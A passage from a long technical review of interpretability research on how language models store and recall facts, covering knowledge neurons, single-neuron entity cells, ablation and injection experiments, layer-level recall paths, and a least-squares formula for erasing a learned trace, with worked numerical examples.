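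*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises doubts about how these neurons are selected. It reports a test of Dai's scoring on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt came from the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Several of them appeared for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, because these neurons mostly promoted function words such as "the". On this account, they direct the flow of processing and can strongly affect the output without storing any fact. The sample is small, though, and the result conflicts with the very low overlap that Dai and colleagues measured between facts with different relations in BERT.

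If a fact has its own neurons, the same ones should be found however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Knowledge Localization*. For each fact, they identified the knowledge neurons for each wording separately, then calculated consistency, the share of all those neurons found for more than one wording. If 20 different neurons are found across five wordings, and two of them are found for more than one wording, the consistency is 0.10.

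In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods. Their consistency averaged 0.03. The remaining facts were classified as consistent, but their average was still below 0.2. Inconsistency was less common in GPT-2, the smaller model, where 42% of facts were classified as inconsistent under all three methods.

Chen and colleagues then erased facts from Llama-3-8B by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

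| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with high and steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

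For most facts, then, erasing the neurons for one wording of a question did not stop the model from answering another wording. Erasing the neurons for every wording removed more of the fact but doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to particular questions, and that attention selects which of them become active. In support of this, weakening the strongest attention connections reduced the activations of a question's knowledge neurons but hardly affected other neurons.

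The result in the last row of the table is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by their average score across wordings, minus a penalty for variation. The effect of erasing the top-ranked neurons carried over fairly well to other wordings, and the erasure did little damage. So some neurons do serve a fact across wordings, though a search based on a single question tends to miss them.

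### Neurons for a memorized passage

A search method can fail to find a memory because the memory is spread out or because the method is poor. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tried to distinguish these causes by putting memories in known places. They trained a model to memorize one new sentence while allowing only the output weights of a random 0.1% of its MLP neurons to change, then tested whether each search method could find those neurons.

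In GPT-2 XL, the top 0.1% of neurons by a score like Dai's included 14% of the neurons that stored the sentence. A method that learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still recites the sentence found 48%. Guessing would find only 0.1%, but Dai's type of score still missed most of a trace that was confined to a few neurons. Search error may therefore explain part of the inconsistency that Chen and colleagues observed.

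Chang and colleagues also looked for text that models had memorized in ordinary training, such as poems, software licenses and the digits of pi. Silencing 0.5% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, chosen by the better method, reduced accuracy on the target passage by 57 percentage points and on the other memorized passages by an average of 5. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, accuracy fell by 58 points on the target and by an average of 15 on the others. The damage to other passages was uneven. Removing one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible were similarly confused with one another.

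The neurons could be shared because the passages are related, in which case no search method could separate them, or the overlap could come from an imprecise search. Either way, 0.5% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL is about 1,500 for a single passage, far more than four. Silencing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers also removed more of a passage than silencing the same number in any single layer except one near the bottom, where it badly damaged the other passages too. But a passage contains many words, and reciting it may take more neurons than naming a capital.

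None of this rules out useful neurons. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that perform one step of a longer inference, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. These neurons are used for one relation across many cities, whereas an entity cell would be used for many relations of one entity.

### The stability score

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for entity cells in seven models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. For each of 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, they wrote prompts that ask about different things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name in each prompt.

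Some neurons are always more active than others. Yona and colleagues corrected for this with 399 general prompts, which gave each neuron a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The standardized activation is z = (a − μ)/σ, and the stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has z-values of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts about Trump. Its mean is 10, its standard deviation is 0.82, and S is about 122. A neuron with values of 2, 10 and 18 has the same mean but a score of only 15. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

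For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, a television series and a film whose titles are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues point out that the search covered all 28 layers, so it could have found top neurons in later ones. But the score may favor early layers. The prompts differ only in a word that comes before the name, and little information about that word can reach the name's last token within the first few layers. Neurons there would therefore vary little from prompt to prompt even if they played no part in recall. This cannot be the full explanation, because the top neurons in models from other families were more widely spread and often deeper.

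A high score also does not show that a neuron is selective, because the formula compares an entity with general text, not with other entities. A neuron that responds equally to every country could therefore get the highest score. But the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, which suggests that most of them are fairly selective.

Another weakness is that Yona and colleagues say they used only two prompts per entity to find the cells. A weak neuron with z-values of 2.000 and 2.002 scores about 4,000, while a strong one with values of 9 and 11 scores 100. Among half a million neurons, some near-ties will occur by chance. Two results suggest that most of the cells did not arise this way. Most spellings and phrasings of Barack Obama's name led to the same neuron. And in a version of the model further trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept their top cell. A near-tie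 that arose by chance would probably disappear when the weights changed.

### Reversing a neuron and silencing it

To test whether a cell was necessary for recalling facts about an entity, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a number α, which they lowered step by step from 1 to −3. They scored the model's recall on a scale anchored at 1 for normal performance and, at the other end, to its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. At α = −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, was 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which also checked that the model had not broken down generally.

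Silencing a neuron means setting α to 0, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. At α = −3, the neuron adds three times its usual output with the opposite sign. Suppose the model recognizes Obama by how far the residual stream extends in a certain direction, and the Obama neuron contributes 1 unit while other neurons contribute 2.

| Treatment of the cell | α | From the cell | From other neurons | Total |
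|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Silenced | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed and tripled | −3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

In this example, silencing the cell (α = 0) leaves two thirds of the signal, and the model might answer as well as before. Reversing and tripling the cell's output (α = −3) also cancels what the other neurons contribute, so the model would fail to recall Obama even though the cell was never necessary. A drop at α = −3 therefore shows that the cell's output can block recall of Obama. Showing that recall depends on the cell would require a drop at α = 0.

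The mouse experiments have no counterpart to this reversal, because a biological neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. Experiments on language models rarely reverse neurons either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), for example, uses four interventions: setting a neuron to zero, to its average, to its value on some other prompt, or to its value on one specially chosen prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers values from other prompts, because networks rarely meet an exact zero in normal operation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warns that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would probably harm a network drastically, whatever the unit does. Minus three times an entity cell's peak may well be such a value.

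The control with Trump only partly addresses this. Multiplying an activation has little effect when the activation is close to zero. If Obama's cell is inactive when the model reads Trump's name, the model will still recall facts about Trump, whatever the value of α. The control therefore confirms that the cell is selective, but it cannot show that the damage to recall about Obama comes from losing what the cell normally does. A better comparison would change the residual stream by the same amount at Obama's name, but in the direction of an unrelated neuron.

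### Injecting Obama into a question about X

To test sufficiency, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to an average over many entities, which marks X as an entity of some kind. Then they set a single neuron, the Obama cell, to a value based on its activation when the model processes his name. They counted a trial as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

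They used only the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression test, and only the 109 of 262 questions that the model could answer by the same standard when it saw the real name. With the right neuron added, the model succeeded on 63.3% of these questions. With no neuron added, or with another entity's neuron, it succeeded on two questions (1.8%). Using the top five neurons instead of one hardly helped. Of the 79 entities with at least one such question, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with several.

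For each entity, the researchers tried nine injection strengths between 1 and 200 and kept the best result. At a strength of 200, the neuron departs from its average 200 times as far as it does when the model reads the name. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength separately for each entity may make the results look better than one fixed strength would. But luck alone cannot explain the results. If each of nine independent attempts had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63%.

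The choice of strength matters more for interpreting the experiment, because a very strong injection may trigger recall in a way that normal reading never does, much like the light that fires all of a mouse's tagged cells at once. But the effect is specific to the entity, since another entity's neuron almost never produced the right answer. This is better evidence than the suppression test that the neuron's output represents a particular entity.

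### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues applied the same procedure to models from four other families. The table gives the number of entities, out of 200, that passed each test, with up to five neurons used for injection. The last column gives the share of altered names (variants, acronyms and translations) that led to exactly the same top cell.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection | Same cell for altered names |
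|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Most of those tried |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

In OLMo-7B, suppression also reduced recall about the control entity, so the effect was not specific to the target entity. Even Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the main model, gave weaker results. The usual test with Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, and the researchers reported a cleaner test with London and Paris.

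Other models may recognize names with groups of neurons, or in directions that do not line up with single neurons, and a search that ranks neurons one at a time would miss both. Alternatively, Qwen2.5-7B may be unusual because of its training data, as Yona and colleagues suggest. Either way, a given model may not have a single neuron for a given person. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neurons for entities as well known as China, Italy and George Washington failed the suppression test.

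There are also too few neurons for every entity to have its own cell. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain only about 114,000 neurons, which also serve other functions. Most entities must therefore share neurons, which fits the finding that reliable cells are more common for popular entities.

### Japan and the Empire of Japan

Three pairs of entities share a top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. These neurons are therefore not grandmother cells. The names in each pair have a word in common. In the human brain, a concept cell responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who acted together but have quite different names.

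In all three of the model's pairs, the two names end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. Closely associated entities whose names lack a shared ending did not share a top neuron. New York and New York City have different top neurons, as do Jesus and "Jesus in Islam", and the film *Alien* and its sequel *Aliens*. Sharing seems to depend more on the wording of the names than on how the entities are related. Two associated entities could still share lower-ranked neurons.

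However, the neurons detect more than the last word of a name. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different top neurons, so the earlier word can matter. "FBI" and the bureau's full name share a top neuron, and "Paris" has the same top neuron when written in several different scripts. In this respect the neurons resemble concept cells, some of which respond to both a person's picture and their written name.

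The shared neurons also show a weakness in the suppression test. The same neuron passed as specific to Japan and as specific to the Empire of Japan, and the same happened with Madrid and its football club. The test cannot detect such sharing when the control entity has an unrelated name.

### Facts or access to facts

An entity cell for Obama could store the facts about him, or it could recognize his name while later layers supply the facts. Several considerations support the second account, which Yona and colleagues favor. They describe the cells as access points to "distributed factual circuits".

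The cells are in early layers, which may mean that they help the model recognize names. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that models assemble pieces of words into whole words mainly in their early layers, in every architecture tested. Recognizing that "Obama", a misspelling of it and a translation of it all refer to the same man would be a natural next step. Many of the 200 entities are also titles such as *Up*, *Seven* and *Cars*, and a prompt like "The origin of Cars" doesn't make clear that it is about a film. The top cells for all three titles passed the suppression test, but a neuron that only helps the model read the word "Cars" might pass too, because the model can't name the film's director if it misreads the title.

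A single neuron also offers very limited control. Its activation is one number, and its output always lies along the same direction. Turning the activation up or down makes the vector at the name more or less like Obama's, but cannot change his spouse without also affecting his birthplace. In their one demonstration of changing only the spouse, Yona and colleagues had to compute a whole vector to add at Obama's name, penalizing changes to other facts about him.

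The cell's output vector could still contain many facts at once. The vector has thousands of components, and later layers could read the spouse from one direction and the birthplace from another. Researchers could test this by leaving the cell intact and blocking the MLP layers after it. If the facts were already in the cell's output, attention could still carry them to the end of the prompt. When Meng and colleagues blocked the later MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, early states lost their effect, which favors the access account. But they tested whole states in a different model, so the experiment still needs repeating with entity cells.

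If the access account is right, a model with its Obama cell reversed still stores the facts about him but can't use his name to retrieve them. It might then be able to retrieve them from a description such as "the 44th president", without using the cell. The facts would not have to be stored in one place either, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) attributes recall to several layers that need not be adjacent.

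## Several routes to the same fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes recall in stages, based on about 1,200 correctly completed prompts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers stopped the final position from attending to certain tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which include the relation (such as "mother tongue"), cut it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject does.

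By that time the model has added a lot to the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into word scores and looked at the 50 highest-scoring words. In the later layers, nearly half of these words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, these words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Canceling the output of early MLP layers, ten at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

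Attention layers helped retrieve facts as well as carrying answers to the final position. For 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at that position already had the model's answer as its top word. In about 30% of these cases, an attention head's weights linked the subject to the answer. About 150 heads held such links, so a complete search of the MLP layers would still have missed part of what the model used. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that GPT-style models rely mostly on early MLP layers, while Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

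### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined individual attention heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. When the model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read the subject and promote related words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position promote countries in general. The model outputs "Italy" because all of these sources promote it, although most of them could not have picked it out alone.

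Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. Every number starts with a score of −1.5, gains 1 if it is divisible by 2, and gains 1 if it is divisible by 3. Only multiples of 6 end above zero, although neither rule tests for divisibility by 6.

Some subject heads promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promoted "basketball". These results come from a small set of hand-written prompts, but they suggest why silencing one component often weakens an answer without removing it. Such partial contributions differ from redundancy, in which one component could produce the answer without the others.

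### Repair after damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used two measures of each layer's importance in a model with 7 billion weights. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer. The second was how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though it should be at least as large, since later layers lose an input too.

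The later layers had changed their behavior. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Certain late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When middle layers were disabled, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that contributes 10 points would therefore appear to contribute only 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

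Only the first reaction looks like a backup. The second requires no spare copy, because the late MLP layers have less to suppress. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. If a layer adds 10 units and the next removes 4, deleting the first layer lowers the total by only 6 units, even though no other component has taken over its function. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, the subject of much of the early work on recall, so ablations may understate a layer's contribution more in newer models.

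### Locking and isolating Angela Merkel

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hail Hochman, Natalie Shapira and Yoav Goldberg asked which layers must process a name before a language model can answer a question about it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. In one example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

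Their first operation, "lock", finds the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copy the vector at Merkel's name after a given layer into all later layers at that position. If the model still answers "German", further processing at that position was not essential. In the example, the earliest such layer is layer 9.

The second operation, "isolate", tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English", and save the vectors. They then pass Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers, feeding the output of each directly into the next. The layers in between receive Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

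The search for a minimal set of layers combines the two operations:

1. Feed Merkel's input vector directly into layer 5, and give the layers below it Gates's vectors. The model answers "English", so this jump skips something necessary.
2. Try layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", and no longer jump works, so layer 4 becomes the first layer of the path.
3. Starting from the output of layer 4, look again for the longest jump that works. It leads to layer 8.
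4. Continue until locking the vector after the latest layer is enough to produce "German", or until the path reaches layer 9.

The search is greedy, taking the longest available jump at each step and never backtracking. "Minimal" here means that no layer can be removed from the path, but a different first jump might have led to a shorter path.

Hochman and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 prompts per model, each with a one-token answer that the model got right. They then repeated the search without the upper limit (layer 9 in the example), which let it find paths that end later. The second search found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages, and its path lengths count the input vector as a step.

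| Model | Path | Length | Last layer | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Primary | 5.91 | 4.61 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alternative | 9.47 | 13.93 | 6.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | Primary | 7.97 | 7.97 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alternative | 10.47 | 18.06 | 10.4 |

"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's primary paths better than Llama's, since 78.6% of Qwen's skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of Llama's. Layer numbers start at 0, so the average primary path in Llama uses about 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers. But in both models, recall nearly always takes more than one layer.

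Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are stored across several layers. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because a layer can be necessary without storing the fact. They note that some layers on a path may only convert the vector into a form that other layers can use. For example, the model may need to join the pieces of Merkel's name to recall any fact about her. If four layers did this and one stored her mother tongue, the path would still have five layers. Comparing the paths for many facts about the same person would help distinguish preparation from storage, since a layer that all the facts need is probably preparing the vector.

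The vector at the end of the path is often not enough either. When the researchers gave Llama's upper layers only that vector, with Gates's vectors everywhere below it, the model failed on 44.5% of prompts. One reason is that later tokens read the name's vector while the model is still building it. In about half of Llama's primary paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the name to a later token.

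### Is the second path a backup?

The alternative paths are deeper partly because the search always takes the longest jump, so it tends to choose deeper layers once they are allowed. The depth also depends on what the skipped layers receive. When Hochman and colleagues gave them Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, the path lengths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. An alternative path may share layers with the primary one, so it is not necessarily a separate copy of the fact.

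Hochman and colleagues caution that their greedy search misses many combinations of layers, so there may be more paths than they found. For about a third of prompts, they could make another path that gave the right answer by joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one. They also do not know whether a model ever uses the alternative paths in normal operation, and suggest that these may be "degenerate remnants of the training process".

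Research on circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that are enough for a task, gives mixed evidence about backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of connections with little overlap contribute nearly the same amounts to the output, either can preserve the model's accuracy. The proof assumes that such sets exist, so evidence for them has to come from searches. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that twenty searches in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found several circuits with little overlap.

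However, differences between circuits can also come from the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two search methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

A stricter test is to remove the first circuit before looking for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the distinction between living and non-living things and found no strong, compact backup circuit in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

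### Several copies or one spread-out trace

If a model has two routes to a fact, each sufficient by itself, it can still recall the fact when only one is disabled. Ablating one site at a time therefore leads researchers to underestimate what the model stores.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found this pattern in small groups of neurons. To complete "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma", the model needed at least one neuron in the group to be active. The paper calls such neurons "degenerate", a term biologists use for different structures that can do the same job. Each neuron may also help store other facts, so deleting one could leave the fact about Dodoma intact but damage another. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended the finding from pairs of neurons to larger sets.

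Lashley's lesion experiments left a similar ambiguity. Small cuts should do little damage to a memory whether it is spread thinly over the cortex or stored in several compact copies, though other experiments could distinguish the two.

| Experiment | Several compact copies | One trace spread over many units |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a few units | Usually no change | A slight weakening |
| Activate one small set alone | Full recall, if the set is a copy | Little or no recall |
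| Remove the most important set, search again, and repeat | Recall survives until the last copy goes | Recall declines with each removal |

The third experiment is the most informative, but only if researchers measure the answer's probability. If they record only whether the answer is the model's top word, a gradual decline can look like a sudden collapse. They also need to follow one fact at a time, because an average over many sudden collapses looks gradual. Lashley compared rats with lesions of different sizes, so his finding that larger lesions caused more forgetting does not show whether a single memory fades gradually or collapses suddenly.

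*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) proposes repeated removal as future work. Its experiments also showed that a model may use different components for the same fact depending on the type of question. The researchers trained a search to find neurons and attention heads whose removal would lower accuracy on one fact in one format, such as multiple choice, without affecting anything else. When they tested OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing these components lowered accuracy by 29–89% in the target format and by at most 8% on other formats and other facts.

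The search rewarded specificity, so this result shows that separable sets exist, but not that each set contains the whole fact. Training records from a related model, OLMo-3-7B, provide independent support. In about 48% of the cases tested, the model could already produce a fact in one format but not in another that it had generally learned to handle.

These sets are not interchangeable copies, since the model did not make up for the loss of one by using the others, except partly when it could reason in writing before answering. In tests on landmark locations with Gemma-2-9B, removing a format's components cut accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers but by only 12–30% with written reasoning. Removing the components for a different format hurt written reasoning more than direct answers. An ablation may therefore appear to erase a fact in one test and leave it largely available in another.

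The paths that Hochman and colleagues found do not match either column of the table exactly. Each path needs several layers, as a spread-out trace would, but a second path can often produce the same answer. The fact may be best described as several overlapping copies, each spread over a few layers. Their method works with whole layers, so the fact could still depend on only a few neurons within each one.

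### Why tracing and editing disagree

Hochman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why, in Hase and colleagues' experiments, causal tracing failed to predict the best layer for editing a fact. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. A second explanation, already familiar from the editing experiments, is that tracing reveals only one of several routes to the fact, while a strong edit can override them all.

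Hochman and colleagues made no edits, so their explanation is untested. It predicts that editing works better in the layers on a fact's path than in those the path skips. The earlier results offer little support for this, since ROME edits in GPT-J succeeded at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried. The second explanation fits those results better. It also implies that installing a new answer should be easier than deleting an old one, because deletion has to block every route.

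### An address and its contents

Yona and colleagues could often make Qwen2.5-7B recall facts about a person by activating one neuron, an entity cell, while Hochman and colleagues found that recall usually takes several layers. Both results can be right if the cell only serves as an address for facts that later layers supply, which is the account Yona and colleagues favor. They left all the later layers working when they activated a cell, so those layers could have supplied the facts.

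The two effects also occur at compatible depths. Nearly all the top entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5, and the primary paths end on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen3. But nobody has shown both effects clearly in the same model, and the evidence for entity cells was much weaker in the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied.

Hochman and colleagues also looked for signs that the model identifies the entity as a step toward retrieving the fact. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into another to see what information the model can extract from it. The second prompt lists names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. The researchers inserted the vector from each layer of a path at the placeholder and checked whether the model wrote out the entity's full name.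 It did so for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and for 9.1% and 6.6% of alternative paths, respectively.

Failure to decode a name is only weak evidence that the model has not identified the person, so these figures do not count strongly against the address account. A library's call number identifies a book without containing its title. Similarly, a vector might distinguish Merkel from everyone else, and lead later layers to her mother tongue, without being enough to reproduce "Angela Merkel" in an unrelated prompt.

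For some of these prompts, the model may also not need to identify the person. "Merkel" is a German surname, and a model could predict her mother tongue from that alone. In about 15% of paths, later tokens needed correct information from the name as early as layer 0, before the model should have been able to look up a fact. This surprised the researchers, but predictions based on the surname might help explain it. Facts that can't be inferred from a name, such as a person's birthday, would be a fairer test.

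The Patchscopes result therefore counts mainly against a strict version of the address account, in which the model always forms a readable identity before it retrieves anything. To test the account directly, researchers could take a model with reliable entity cells, map the paths for several facts about one person, and then silence that person's cell without reversing it. If the cell is the only address, neither the primary nor the alternative paths should retrieve any of the facts. If the alternative paths still work, the model has another way to find them.

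## Extracting a trace that is spread across every layer

A fact can involve every neuron in a layer and still be separable from other facts. Suppose two people talk at once and two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up both voices, so deleting one recording removes neither voice. But if we ignore echoes and delays, subtracting the right multiple of one recording from the other cancels one voice completely.

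Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, proposed a formula that does something similar with the weights of a trained network. The paper's plain-language summary describes knowledge as "smeared across millions of tangled connections". The formula needs examples of what to remove and what to keep, but no further training.

### The four tests as equations

The formula applies to one weight matrix at a time. Let W be the matrix after training and W₀ the matrix before training. The columns of X⁺ are the layer's input vectors when the network processes the target, such as pictures of cats, and the columns of X⁻ are its input vectors for the references, such as pictures of dogs and trucks. Kwon and colleagues look for a matrix W⁺, the part of W that serves the target, and turn the four tests for a memory trace into requirements on it.

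| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adding W⁺ to the untrained weights gives the trained response to the target: (W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ ≈ WX⁺ |
| Necessity | Subtracting W⁺ from the trained weights restores the untrained response: (W − W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₀X⁺ |
| Specificity | Adding or subtracting W⁺ leaves the response to the references unchanged: W⁺X⁻ ≈ 0 |
| Reactivation | The trace has to reproduce the layer's internal response, not just the network's final answer |

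The equations for sufficiency and necessity both rearrange to W⁺X⁺ ≈ (W − W₀)X⁺. In a single layer of weights the effects add, so a trace that passes one test also passes the other. In mice, by contrast, activating tagged cells and silencing them are separate experiments, and either can fail when the other works. Both tests are also needed for a trace that spans many layers with nonlinear functions between them, because the effects no longer simply add.

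In their language-model experiments, Kwon and colleagues only subtracted traces, which tests necessity and specificity. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, they also added traces, which strengthened features such as glasses. But that network had already learned what glasses look like, so strengthening the feature was easier than giving it to an untrained network.

To get a usable formula, Kwon and colleagues set W₀ to zero, arguing that random starting weights contain no learned structure. The trace should then reproduce the layer's whole response to the target and give no response to the references. Usually no matrix does both exactly, so the best compromise minimizes the sum of the squared errors:

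|(W⁺ − W)X⁺|² + |W⁺X⁻|²

Setting the derivative to zero gives W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = WΣ⁺, and therefore

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

- Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ is a square table with a row and a column for each input neuron. Each entry multiplies the activations of two neurons and adds up the products over all the target examples, so it records which neurons the target activates together.
- Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ is the same table for the references.
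- The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse. It equals the ordinary inverse when there is one, and otherwise ignores directions that no example uses.
- Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† is the projector, which acts as a filter on the layer's input. It passes what is distinctive of the target and blocks what belongs to the references. If both use a direction, it passes roughly the target's share of the activity there.
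- W turns whatever passes the filter into the layer's output.

To erase the target, the operator replaces W with W − αW⁺, where α is the strength of the edit. ROME also solves this kind of least-squares problem, but it writes a chosen new value into one matrix. Kwon and colleagues in effect set the new value to zero, and they edit every layer.

### Two neurons, then one input too many

Suppose a layer has two input neurons, the target input is (1, 0), and the only reference is (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap considerably, with a cosine of 0.6. The tables are

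Σ⁺ = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

The first row of the projector is (1, −0.75), and the second is zero. For the target, (1, 0), the first row gives 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1, so the edit removes the whole response. For the reference, (0.6, 0.8), it gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit changes nothing. Deleting everything along the target's direction would have removed 0.6 times as much from the reference as from the target.

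Adding a second reference, (0, 1), changes the first row of the projector to (0.82, −0.24). The edit then has the following effects, in multiples of the layer's original response to the target.

| Input | Change with one reference | Change with both references |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | −1 | −0.82 |
| Reference (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.30 |
| Second reference (0, 1) | +0.75, unprotected | +0.24 |

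The edit now leaves 18% of the target and disturbs both references. The same problem would arise if two microphones recorded three speakers, because no combination of the two recordings can cancel two voices and keep the third. Exact removal is possible only if the target input is not a weighted sum of the reference inputs. With two neurons, two references that point in different directions make exact removal impossible, because every input is a weighted sum of them.

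Crowding therefore hinders clean removal more than overlap does. The difference grows when the references are more frequent than the target, as they normally are. If each reference occurs ten times as often as the target, the edit with one reference is still exact, but the edit with two removes only 31% of the target.

Overlap between the target and a reference can also make the edit disturb the responses to unlisted inputs. If the only reference had a cosine of 0.99 with the target, the first row would be about (1, −7). The edit would still remove the response to the target and preserve the response to the reference, but it would shift the response to (0, 1) by seven times the original response to the target.

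### Removing a class of pictures

Kwon and colleagues first tried the formula on networks that classify small photographs. They removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and compared the result with a network retrained without that class. For each of three sets of pictures (the removed class, the other classes, and a test set), they subtracted the difference between the two networks' accuracies from 1, then multiplied the three results to get a score. Two networks retrained separately scored 0.999 against each other. Trace removal scored 0.984, and the best competing method scored 0.956. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the lead was negligible, at 0.983 to 0.980.

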